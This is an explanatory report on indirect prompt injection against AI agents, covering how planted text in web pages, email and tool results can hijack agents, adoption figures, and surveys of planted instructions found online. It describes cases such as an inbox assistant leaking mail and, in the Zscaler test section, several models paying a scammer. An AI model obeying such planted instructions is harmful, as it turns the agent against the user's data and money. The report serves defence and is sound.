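# Are defences ready for AI agents that read web pages, email and other outside content?

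## How can text an agent reads take control of it?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions through tools. It can open web pages, search a mailbox, send messages, edit files or run code. Much of what an agent reads is *outside content*, meaning material that comes from neither its user nor its developer, such as web pages, incoming email, shared documents and tool results. In an *indirect prompt injection*, someone places instructions in outside content so that an agent reading it will follow them. If the agent then takes an action that the attacker requested and the user did not, the attacker has hijacked it. An attacker can do this without a password or access to the user's computer, as long as they can put text where the agent will read it.

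### The agent loop

A language model only turns text into more text. Ordinary software around the model, which developers call a harness, handles everything else the agent does. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explained how the model and harness work together in a loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and described this loop as the core of every AI agent.

The harness first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. It converts this text into tokens, which are numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word, and sends them to the model. The model produces new tokens that form either an answer to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The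 model then takes that result into account in its next output. This repeats until the model answers the user instead of requesting another tool. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

A tool's result reaches the model the same way the user's request does, as text in the prompt, and it stays there. In Codex, each new prompt contains the whole previous one, so a web page the agent opened at its third step is still in the prompt at its fortieth, unless the harness has condensed the conversation to save space. The page also stays in the prompt when the user makes later requests in the same conversation.

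### One sequence, no enforced boundary

Developers do label the parts of a prompt. OpenAI's (2025) guide to the prompt format for its gpt-oss models lists five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Special tokens mark where each message begins, which role it belongs to and where its content starts. The guide also ranks the roles for when instructions conflict, with tool results at the bottom. But it describes this ranking as a hierarchy "that the model applies". The model has learned in training to tend to follow that order, and no separate component checks that it does.

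The same guide describes a similar gap with output formats. A developer can specify a format in the prompt, but this only influences the model. To guarantee the format, the developer has to enforce it with a formal grammar while the model is producing its output. A grammar can reject a badly formed email command, but it can't determine whether the user or a stranger's web page prompted a well-formed one.

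The mixing goes deeper than the prompt's layout. A standard model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, using one table for all text. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, pointed out that a word therefore starts with the same embedding whether it came from the developer or from an attacker. Later layers can use position and context to infer where the word came from, but this is inference, and it can go wrong. For two equally likely sources, trusted and untrusted, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart is

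½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how distinct the two sources' internal representations are. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.98, even a perfect guesser would be wrong one time in a hundred.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering, but says they "do not create a hard security boundary".

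### A message addressed to the assistant

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's inbox. The assistant can search the mailbox and read and send messages. The model generates a request for the new messages, and the harness adds twelve of them to the prompt. Eleven are ordinary, but the twelfth is written to the assistant instead of the user and contains a request to send some of the user's correspondence to an outside address.

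The assistant may ignore the request and give the user a sound summary, but the user will not know that anyone attempted an attack. Or it may tell the user that one message contains instructions for an AI assistant and that it has not followed them. This is better because the user can then warn others or delete the message.

Or the assistant may obey. The model then outputs a tool request to find the correspondence, followed by one to send it. The harness runs both because they look exactly like requests that serve the user. The model may then write a good summary, and the user may notice nothing.

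The amount of harm depends on what the agent can access and do. An assistant that cannot send anything could still give a distorted summary, but it could not leak the correspondence. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) identified the dangerous combination as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The inbox assistant has all three, and some design rules for agents remove one of them.

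Users often want an agent to act on what it reads, so a developer can't rely on a flat rule that nothing in an email ever counts as an instruction. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, gave the example of an email asking when a company's next model will be released. The email is only data if the user has asked for a summary, but the same email gives the agent a task if the user has asked it to reply to new messages. That task may conflict with a company rule against sharing project details. The model therefore has to work out from the user's request, each time, whether to treat an email as data or as a task.

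Kariyappa and Suh divided that work into three steps, any of which can fail. The model must identify the relevant instructions, settle conflicts between them by rank, and produce an output that follows the result. In one test, the model wrote in its reasoning that it must not reveal a secret code, then revealed the code in its answer. They also told the model Gemma-4-31B-IT to answer only in English and later asked it for a reply in French. It kept to the English rule 61.7% of the time after one unrelated exchange, and never after eight. When asked directly whether the two instructions conflicted, it was almost always right. The conflicting request was an ordinary chat message, not text planted in outside content, so these figures don't measure hijacking. But they do suggest a weakness in long agent runs, where tool results pile up between the developer's rules and the model's next action.

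### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers have faced a similar problem in SQL injection. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can then make the database run it, and so read or change records that should be off limits. A technique called the parameterised query reliably prevents this. The program sends the command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database treats that text as a value whatever it contains, so an attacker gains nothing by rephrasing it.

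David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in the December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the resemblance between the two attacks misleads people. A database handles commands and values differently, and parameterised queries enforce this difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Filters that look for attacks, training that favours the developer's instructions and marks around outside text all try to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it. He wrote that it is therefore "very possible" that prompt injection will never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

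David C proposed treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its powers by someone who lacks those powers. He said developers should accept that the trick will sometimes work, limit what the system can do when it does, and drop the application if the remaining risk is too great. He was worried partly because of the history of SQL injection attacks, which peaked around 2010. By then a great many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves, and a decade of breaches followed before safer defaults became common.

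David C makes a strong case that current models have no counterpart to the parameterised query. That is reason enough to distrust any product whose maker promises to stop prompt injection outright. It does not prove that the problem is permanent, and David C does not claim that it does. It also does not show how often attacks succeed, which could be rarely or often even if nobody can fully remove the weakness.

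The claim that language models inherently cannot tell instructions from data is based on how developers build them now, and researchers have tried building them differently. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) altered several small models so that a word has one embedding when it appears in an instruction and a rotated version of that embedding when it appears in data. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary examples, without training them to resist attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of tests and from 45% to 36% on a harder set. This weakens the claim, because it shows that a model can carry the distinction from its first layer onward. But such a model still sometimes obeys instructions in the data, and the method works only where the surrounding software already knows which text is which.

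Pant and colleagues went further than the NCSC and offered a proof. They considered models that process trusted and untrusted text together and also decide on sensitive actions, such as whether to use a tool. They concluded that no defence working wholly inside such a model can guarantee that those decisions stay the same when an attacker re-encodes a text without changing its meaning. The proof is limited, however, because it assumes, rather than derives, that trusted and untrusted text overlap in the model's deeper internal states. Even the guarantee it rules out would let decisions depend on what outside text means, and many planted instructions do their damage through their plain meaning. Most important for anyone building an agent, the result does not cover systems in which a separate mechanism outside the model decides which actions may go ahead, so such a system may still be secure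 even if an attacker can fool its model.

Even perfectly separating instructions from data would not stop every attack. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), false data can mislead an agent that follows no outside instructions, for example by supplying a bad value for a tool to use. An agent that treats an invoice only as data may still send money to the fraudulent account listed on it.

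Developers and critics now largely agree that prompt injection remains unsolved. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser* quotes OpenAI as saying later that December that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though the company was optimistic that quick responses could keep reducing the risk. In June 2026, the security researcher Ariel Fogel still described it as an unsolved architectural problem (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

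### From a translation prank to planted web pages

The weakness came to light before agents were in wide use. According to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), the company Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection". That September, the data scientist Riley Goodside showed publicly that a sentence submitted to the model GPT-3 for translation could make it do something other than translate it. A day later, Willison gave the problem its lasting name, "prompt injection", in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), although a Twitter user had used the phrase in May. By the end of the week, he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection.

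In those first cases, the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker targets an ordinary user without directly accessing that user's system. They showed that text on a web page, invisible to a human reader, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page. They argued that having a model process retrieved outside material is comparable to running a stranger's code. They also foresaw attacks on assistants that can read a user's email and send messages, which few people had at the time.

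### Grades of evidence

Reports of injection range from a suspicious line on a web page to a documented theft. The difference is often lost in headlines, so we sort the reports into four grades.

| Grade | What the evidence shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text found | Someone has put instructions for AI systems into live outside content | Whether any agent read the text, or obeyed it |
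| Demonstration | Researchers hijacked an agent on their own accounts or test systems | Whether real attackers do the same |
| Disclosed vulnerability | A shipped product had a flaw, which someone reported to its maker and made public | Whether anyone exploited the flaw |
| Confirmed incident | A real adversary's attack affected a real user or organisation, and the victim, the maker or an investigator documented it | How many similar attacks nobody noticed |

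Even specialist writing sometimes presents vulnerabilities and possible attacks as incidents. Rijo calls EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the "first industrial-scale casualty" of prompt injection. But Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no customers harmed by it, so EchoLeak is a disclosed vulnerability. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists three "production incidents" but describes what an attacker can do in each, with no victim or date. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that tracks harm from AI, uses a simpler distinction between incidents and hazards, which are situations that could plausibly lead to harm. Its *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025) classifies OpenAI's warning about its browser as a hazard.

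Injection, in which an outsider turns an agent against its user, can also be confused with misuse, in which the user directs the agent to write malware or break into a network. Chu sets misuse aside as a different subject, yet cites an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic, as evidence that attackers are exploiting weaknesses in agents. The spies were operating the agent themselves, so the campaign is weak evidence about whether an agent will obey instructions in a stranger's email.

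Agents can also do harm without an attacker, by misreading a request and deleting the wrong folder, or by pursuing a task in ways nobody asked for. Greshake and colleagues noted that Bing Chat produced unsettling and hostile replies soon after its launch without any adversarial prompting. Limits on what an agent may do can reduce the damage in all of these cases, but a filter that looks for planted instructions does not help when the harmful request comes from the user or the error comes from the model.

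## How widely are these agents used, and what can they reach?

OpenAI's count of weekly agent users rose from 1.6 million in early 2026 to more than 35 million by the end of September. The first figure, from OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone*, covers only Codex. The second, announced at OpenAI's developer day, also includes ChatGPT Work, a newer office agent, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Surveys conducted before ChatGPT Work's release found that far fewer people used agents than used AI of any kind.

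### The main kinds of agent

| Kind | Examples and launch dates | What it works on |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic browser | Opera Neon (May 2025), Perplexity's Comet (July 2025), OpenAI's Atlas (October 2025, closed August 2026) | Web pages, including sites where the user has signed in |
| Assistant in an email or office suite | Microsoft 365 Copilot (November 2023), Gemini in Gmail and Google Docs | Mail, documents, calendars, chats |
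| Coding agent | Claude Code (February 2025), Codex (spring 2025) | Code repositories and the command line |
| Agent that operates a computer | ChatGPT's new desktop app (July 2026) | Any program the user could click or type in |
| Self-hosted personal agent | OpenClaw (November 2025) | Whatever its owner connects to it |

These kinds of agent are merging. On 9 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for documents, email and other connected apps, and merged the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app (*ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, 2026). The desktop app now has a built-in browser, a coding agent and a "Computer Use" function that clicks, types and moves files in the background.

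Standalone AI browsers drew a lot of attention but few users. 腾讯科技 traced the 2025 launches listed in the table in *297天后回收Atlas，OpenAI产品战略之变*. AI browsers together held less than 1% of the browser market over the year to August 2026, while Chrome kept about two thirds, according to 极客公园's *OpenAI用1年时间证明，你并不用为AI换浏览器* (2026). OpenAI's Atlas only ever ran on macOS. By July, Perplexity's Comet was losing momentum and its rival Dia was turning to business customers, as Clubic reported in *OpenAI ferme ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet est au point mort* (2026).

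People had a practical reason not to switch browsers, because switching means moving bookmarks, passwords and payment details, whereas adding an AI extension to Chrome takes two clicks. OpenAI moved the agent functions of its Atlas browser into the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension, so browser market share is now a poor guide to how many people let an agent browse for them.

Assistants inside email and office software have spread further. The polling firm Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 US adults for the research group Epoch AI in March. About half had used an AI service in the past week, and 27% of those users had at some point used AI inside another app, such as Copilot in Word or Gemini in Gmail. Many of them will only have asked for a summary or a draft, so the 27% doesn't measure how many let the assistant act. Self-hosted agents are the hardest to count, because they run on their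 owners' machines and often need no account with the maker.

### Why OpenAI's numbers are hard to read

Codex had more than 5 million weekly users on 2 June, over six times as many as in February, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). About 20% were knowledge workers rather than developers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. After the July launch, OpenAI began publishing a combined figure for Codex and ChatGPT Work. It passed 9 million within a week and 10 million by 21 July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). In October, 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026) put it above 40 million, but that number appears only in an AI-generated summary of the article, so the September figure of 35 million is safer to use.

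字母榜, in *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026), questioned this count while it was rising by about a million a day. OpenAI had not explained what counted as active use. Some of the new users may have been ChatGPT customers who triggered an agent function for the first time, perhaps without meaning to. OpenAI was also giving away extra usage by lifting the five-hour limits on its Plus, Business and Pro plans and refreshing everyone's allowance at each new million.

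The sevenfold rise between June and September reflects partly real growth and partly a wider definition and a promotion. Even taken at face value, 35 million is only about 3% of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week. That is still a very large number of people to start using agents so quickly, and a security team that planned in the spring for developers using Codex would have faced a much larger and different group of users by autumn.

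### What the other measures count

Several widely quoted figures cover AI of any kind, so they don't show how many people use agents. Gallup found that 16% of US employees used AI daily in August 2026, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. These figures include employees who only ask a chatbot to do things like reword a paragraph. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, based on a July survey of 1,106 employed US adults, also covers AI of any kind, though "delegate" in its title may suggest agents.

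In an Ipsos survey, 9% of people who had used AI in the past week said they had ever used a system that "autonomously completed tasks". That is between 4% and 5% of all US adults, not counting anyone who had tried an agent but used no AI that week. The survey took place four months before ChatGPT Work launched, so the share is probably higher now.

In the same survey, 9% of recent users said they had used an autonomous system, but 48% had asked an AI to search the web for them, and 41% had asked one to summarise or analyse a long document or web page. An AI that searches the web is reading outside content, whether or not its user thinks of it as an agent. Far more than 9% of recent users are therefore exposed to planted instructions, though an assistant that can only search and answer can do less harm than an autonomous system.

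The best figures for companies come from McKinsey's annual survey. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems built on foundation models that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps by themselves. Among respondents at organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at about 22%. Of the large organisations, 31% were scaling coding agents.

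"Scaling" describes a stage of a company's plans, though, and a company can reach that stage in just one department. Also, more than 70% of the respondents who said how AI affected their own work were executives or senior managers. They may know their company's official programme well but know little about what their staff have installed.

Jason Li estimated in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November that the amount of agent work the world's AI chips could do had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity in general. He based the estimate on chip sales and an index of how well chips run AI models. The estimate does not measure the number of users, and capacity can grow much faster than that number if each person runs more agents for longer. At OpenAI, for example, the value of the coding-agent work that its own researchers use has recently been doubling about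 every month.

This kind of growth may matter more for security than the number of users, because an agent that works for hours and opens hundreds of pages has many more chances to encounter a planted instruction than one that answers a single question. None of these measures captures how much outside content agents read, which defenders would most like to know.

### What an agent can reach

A browsing agent gets much of its power from the websites its user is signed in to. After someone signs in, the website stores a small file called a cookie in the browser and treats any request that carries the cookie as coming from that person. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI warned Atlas users not to share cookie files unless they trusted the recipient and understood what access the files might give. An agent working in a signed-in browser has the same access,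 so it can read private messages, change settings and, where a shop has saved a card, spend money. The browser in the new ChatGPT desktop app supports account logins.

Agents can also reach outside content without a browser. ChatGPT's plugins link it to Gmail, Outlook, Slack, Microsoft Teams, Google Drive, SharePoint and customer databases such as Salesforce. The user chooses which to connect, and ChatGPT can then consult them without being asked each time. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets any developer offer a tool to any compatible agent. Many agents accept tools this way, and each tool a user adds brings text from another party into the prompt.

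Coding agents read and change files and run commands, often on a machine that also holds passwords for other systems. Codex can now work across several repositories in one project. It can also help review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code and can come from strangers if the project is open-source.

An agent's reach also depends on where it runs. OpenAI says ChatGPT Work runs in the cloud when people use it on the web or a phone, while the desktop version can also use local files and programs with the user's permission (quoted in Willison, 2026). An attacker who hijacks the agent may reach the user's connected accounts and, on the desktop, files on the user's computer too.

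Agents do some of this work with nobody watching. ChatGPT's Scheduled Tasks can run at set times or in response to events, and OpenAI's examples include updating a presentation whenever new feedback arrives by email. An outsider can trigger a task like that by sending a message. ChatGPT Work can also send reports and publish websites at a public address. A user who connects a mailbox and turns these functions on has combined all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta".

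### The permissions people grant

There is very little public data on which of these powers people actually give their agents. OpenAI said in its launch post that users decide what ChatGPT Work can access, when it should check in and when it needs approval. The post does not include figures on how many users connect a mailbox or let the agent act without asking.

Polls suggest that people are cautious about AI agents, at least when money is involved. YouGov found that 56% of Americans would not let an AI shop for them at all, and another 24% would insist on approving every transaction. But people often accept things in practice that they reject in polls, especially when the choice appears on a setup screen they have to get through to finish a task.

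Companies have more formal controls. Administrators of ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans can decide who has access to the agent, which tools it can connect to and which actions it can take. On the web, they can also restrict its browsing and network access. It is unknown how many administrators have tightened these settings. OpenAI has also added an automatic review, in which another model checks important actions before the agent takes them.

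A company's controls also don't cover everyone who works there. In an Ipsos survey of people who had used AI for work, half had used only a personal subscription or a service without a subscription, and a third had used only what their employer provided. The survey covered AI in general, but if people adopt agents the same way, many agents will handle company email and documents under settings that no administrator chose. The ChatGPT desktop app, including its agents, is available on the free plan.

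### Advice to wait

In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers for now. Its analysts said the default settings put convenience ahead of security and the browsers could send the contents of open tabs to the maker's servers, and they also warned of prompt injection. OpenAI kept its Atlas browser available despite its own admission about prompt injection that month.

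OpenAI closed Atlas eight months later, and the reporting points to business reasons rather than a concession to critics. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) says the company was cutting side projects to compete with Anthropic. 腾讯科技 likewise reports that OpenAI was concentrating its staff and computing power on ChatGPT, Codex and business customers. The agentic browsing that worried Gartner continued in the desktop app and the Chrome extension.

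This makes the advice harder to follow. A company could block Atlas by keeping one program off its computers. For the same protection, it now has to control both a function inside an app that staff may need for other work and an extension to a browser they already have.

In a survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, about one respondent in five said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, and about one in ten said so of agents in particular. Even so, 60% expected their organisation to spend more on AI over the next year. The 6% of respondents who credited AI with the largest effect on profits were more than three times as likely as the rest to be scaling agents in most business functions. They were also much more likely to be working on the risk of unauthorised or unintended actions, so the organisations now adopting agents after them are, on average, less prepared for that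 risk.

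## What planted instructions have been found on the public web?

Researchers have found instructions for AI systems on thousands of public web pages. In most cases the site's own operator put them there, often to confuse or turn away the programs that collect web text for AI companies. A small number would make a user lose money or data if an agent obeyed them, and real scammers planted some of these. Almost all of this evidence is of the weakest grade, "planted text found".

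### One page in 124,000

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest measurement so far, a search of 1.2 billion web pages on 24.8 million hosts (separate site or server addresses). The pages made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

The researchers collected typical injection phrases from papers, industry reports and published demonstrations, then expanded the list to 3,963 phrases by substituting synonyms. Many pages that contain such a phrase are only tutorials or news stories about prompt injection, so the researchers checked what each match was for. They grouped matches with the same wording and position, labelled whole groups where they could, and read the rest one at a time. Of 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, they confirmed 12,075 as injections, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. That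 is about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

They also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet, and confirmed another 3,312 instances, for a total of 15,387. These extra instances don't help estimate how common planted instructions are, because a search for known phrases returns only the pages that match.

The researchers accepted every match in an HTTP header without reading it in context. A header is information that a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display. The shortcut is reasonable, since people don't write tutorials in headers. But header matches make up just over half of the total (7,887 of 15,387 instances), and they don't reach the model if an agent's harness passes on only the text of a page.

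A few operators also account for much of the total. One instruction, to write a story on a given subject, appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Another, to repeat a fixed text endlessly, appears on 1,018 hosts, half the hosts in the combined data. One unusual header accounts for almost exactly the same number of instances and hosts, so this instruction probably comes from a shared server configuration rather than a thousand separate decisions.

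If each of the 35 million people who use OpenAI's agents in a week had an agent open ten random pages, the agents would meet a planted instruction about 2,800 times in 350 million page views. Real agents don't pick pages at random. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites than on less popular ones, so an agent that keeps to well-known sites will meet fewer planted instructions. An agent that follows search results may meet more, because some scammers push their pages up the search rankings.

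### Who puts them there, and why

Site operators were responsible for 81% of the instances in Common Crawl. Another 18% were in material that others had supplied to a platform, such as job adverts and marketplace listings. Only 220 instances, about 2%, were in comments and other user posts. An attacker can use comments to reach agents through a site that users already trust, without having to build a site or attract visitors. Few people seem to have tried this, at least with the phrases on the researchers' list.

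Khodayari and colleagues then inferred each instruction's purpose from its wording. The table covers all 15,387 instances. The shares add up to more than 100% because one instruction can have several purposes.

| Apparent purpose | Instances | Share | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce junk | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
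| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Replace the AI's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Promote a product, site or person | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or the developer's instructions | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

The researchers class disruption as offensive and the protection of content as defensive, but the two overlap. One instruction calls for random numbers and also states that anyone who trains a model on the site agrees to release all their own intellectual property into the public domain. A site owner who feeds junk to a crawler may well see it as self-defence. More aggressive disruption is much rarer, with 157 instances containing the kind of command that would delete files or databases.

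Instructions that expose bots also have ordinary uses. An employer can add a line to a job advert that helps identify applications written by AI. Other sites include an instruction for AI visitors to open a particular address, so the operator can detect their visits.

Even a well-meant instruction can spoil the work of an agent whose user only wanted a summary. Such instructions also make filters harder to build. A filter that flags every planted instruction will mostly flag copyright notices and jokes, and users who see many of these alarms may start to ignore them.

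In April 2026, Google reported a similar mixture from its own search of Common Crawl, whose monthly editions each hold two to three billion pages. Google first picked out pages with well-known injection phrases. Its Gemini model then judged what the text was for and whether it was out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results. Most of what remained fell into a few categories:

- pranks, such as asking an AI to change its tone
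- guidance meant to improve an AI's summary of the page
- attempts to make an AI recommend a business
- attempts to keep AI agents away, including one that sent them to a page of text that never finishes loading
- attempts to steal data
- attempts to destroy files on the user's computer

Google calls the last two malicious. It found only a few attempts at theft, and the example it published is a site author's experiment. It saw no significant number of advanced attacks, such as the data extraction methods that security researchers published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet used that research at scale.

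Khodayari and colleagues found 13 attempts to obtain secrets, on ten pages, which supports the same conclusion. However, the two studies are not fully independent, because both drew on Common Crawl and began with known phrases. They are therefore likely to have missed the same planted instructions.

### How often models obey what is out there

Khodayari and colleagues also tested how models respond to these instructions. They picked 100 different instructions at random, each with a page that contained it, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Every model received each page in four forms: plain text, HTML code, the server's raw response including headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The researchers checked the answers from all 5,200 runs by hand.

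The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate varied widely with the form of the page, from 3.9% for plain text to 1.1% each for HTML and snapshots and 0.2% for raw responses. HTML code shows when a passage is a comment or has invisible formatting. Once a program strips out the code, the planted text looks like any other sentence. Small models did worst, following 8.0% of the instructions in plain text. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, together followed 0.6% of the instructions across all four forms.

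Some of the low rates reflect runs that failed rather than models that resisted the planted instructions. In 20% of runs with HTML and 26% of runs with raw responses, the page was too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and the run ended in an error. In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction but followed it anyway.

The plain-text rate may be too low, because headers and code comments are not part of a page's ordinary text and some of the 100 instructions may have been missing from that version. More importantly, most of these instructions are crude and nobody had tuned them to a particular model, so the results do not show what a skilled attacker could achieve. The results also measure only what models wrote in a summary. None of the models had tools, so none could act for the attacker.

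### Scams written for agents

Security companies have found more worrying examples, though they also sell protection against them. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, comes from Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells web filtering and a secure browser. The paper uses data that Unit 42's own systems collect about websites.

Unit 42's main case is a scam page advertising "military glasses", with a fake discount and fake customer comments. The page contains hidden instructions for any AI system that reviews advertisements to approve it. Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts on the page, using different ways to conceal or encode the request. It presents the case as the first real-world bypass of an AI ad reviewer, but also says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a reviewer in use. The evidence therefore shows that a real scammer tried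 to fool an AI reviewer, which is new, but not that the attempt succeeded.

Of the planted instructions Unit 42 found, 28.6% were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data, and 9.5% to get past content moderation. Unit 42 does not give the counts behind these percentages or the number of pages it examined, so readers cannot work out how common each type is on the web.

It also grades severity by the harm an instruction would do if it worked, so a hidden comment telling an AI to delete its database is rated "critical" even if AIs are unlikely to obey it. Google found similar commands and thought most came from individual site authors running experiments or pranks.

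Khodayari and colleagues' crawl study found that human visitors could not see 87% of the instances, but in Unit 42's data visible text was the most common way to deliver an instruction, at 37.8%. The difference may arise because the groups searched in different ways and headers alone make up half the crawl study's total. A defence that looks only for hidden text would miss much of what Unit 42 found.

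In April, Forcepoint, which sells web filtering, reported ten live sites containing planted instructions. Sewani found them by searching Forcepoint's telemetry for four phrases (*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*). One of the ten, a page with a hidden request to send $5,000 through PayPal, was already on Unit 42's list.

Some of the others look less like attacks than Sewani suggests. One is a request for AI systems to credit the site's author and keep mentioning cows. Another is a request for a secret API key, a code that gives a program access to an online service. Sewani treats this as attempted theft, but the same text includes a request for AI systems not to give away the "flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking competition. The page may therefore be a puzzle whose author wanted to stop contestants from using AI.

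Sewani also argued that similar wording on several sites suggests organised tools rather than isolated experiments. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates covering 95% of instances, but no evidence of coordination. People copying a well-known phrase would produce the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the Google and Forcepoint findings and noted that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

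Better evidence of organised fraud came in July from Zscaler, whose cloud security platform detects such pages. Its *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns. In the first, someone built a fake documentation site for a piece of Python software and filled it with keywords to raise its search ranking. A coding agent that looked up an error there would find hidden text saying that the fix was to buy a $3 developer licence, along with a way to pay. The page showed human visitors the same payment options.

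Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linking to a similar site. One of those sites was also on Unit 42's list, so adding up the companies' cases would count some of them twice.

The cryptocurrency wallet on the fake documentation site had received payments, but these are not evidence that any agent paid. They were for larger amounts than the scam asked for, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks.

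The second campaign used a copy of the website of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a lookalike address. The copy contained hidden text with instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official site and rank it first.

Zscaler tested both campaigns on 26 models, using an agent it had built. For the first, it gave the agent a payment tool with no spending limit and no real money. Four models paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the second, no model accepted the fake DeBank site when the real one was there for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when other web sources were present, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source.

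These were demonstrations in a sandbox, although Zscaler calls the result "measurable real-world impact". The test shows that some fairly recent models would pay a scammer if the request looked like a normal step in their task and nothing limited their spending. A spending limit or a request for approval might have stopped the payment. The figure of four models out of 26 is not an attack success rate, because calculating one would require the number of attempts on each model.

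### Are the numbers rising?

Google repeated its scan on several editions of the archive and found 32% more malicious instances in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no counts, so the increase could amount to a handful of sites if the starting number was small, as its other findings suggest.

*Hidden prompts in HTML*, by the web-data company Dataprovider, reports that the number of hosts containing one well-known injection phrase was stable until June 2024, jumped that July and kept growing through 2025. The article connects the jump with the spread of AI browsers, but Opera Neon, Comet and Atlas did not launch until 2025. The count may also include articles about prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues discarded more than half of their Common Crawl matches for similar reasons.

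The researchers also checked the Internet Archive for older copies of the pages they kept. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already had a planted instruction. Those copies date from late 2024, when crawlers and chatbots were a more likely target than agents that could act for a user.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026*, published in July 2026, describes a much steeper rise. Detections of longer malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May, approaching 1% of all the prompts the company observed. These figures cover prompts sent to AI systems, not web pages, and Check Point sells security products to organisations.

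Check Point takes this as a sign of indirect injection, because attacks in outside content tend to be longer. That is plausible, but long malicious prompts can also come from users trying to get around a model's rules or companies testing their own defences. The 1% also can't be compared with the figure of one page in 124,000, because it is a share of prompts, not web pages.

Both Common Crawl studies describe the web before most of the growth in agent use. Khodayari and colleagues searched an archive edition from October 2025, and the last edition Google searched was from February 2026. Attackers have much more to gain now than when these pages went online. Google expects attempts to become more numerous and more sophisticated.

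### What the scans miss

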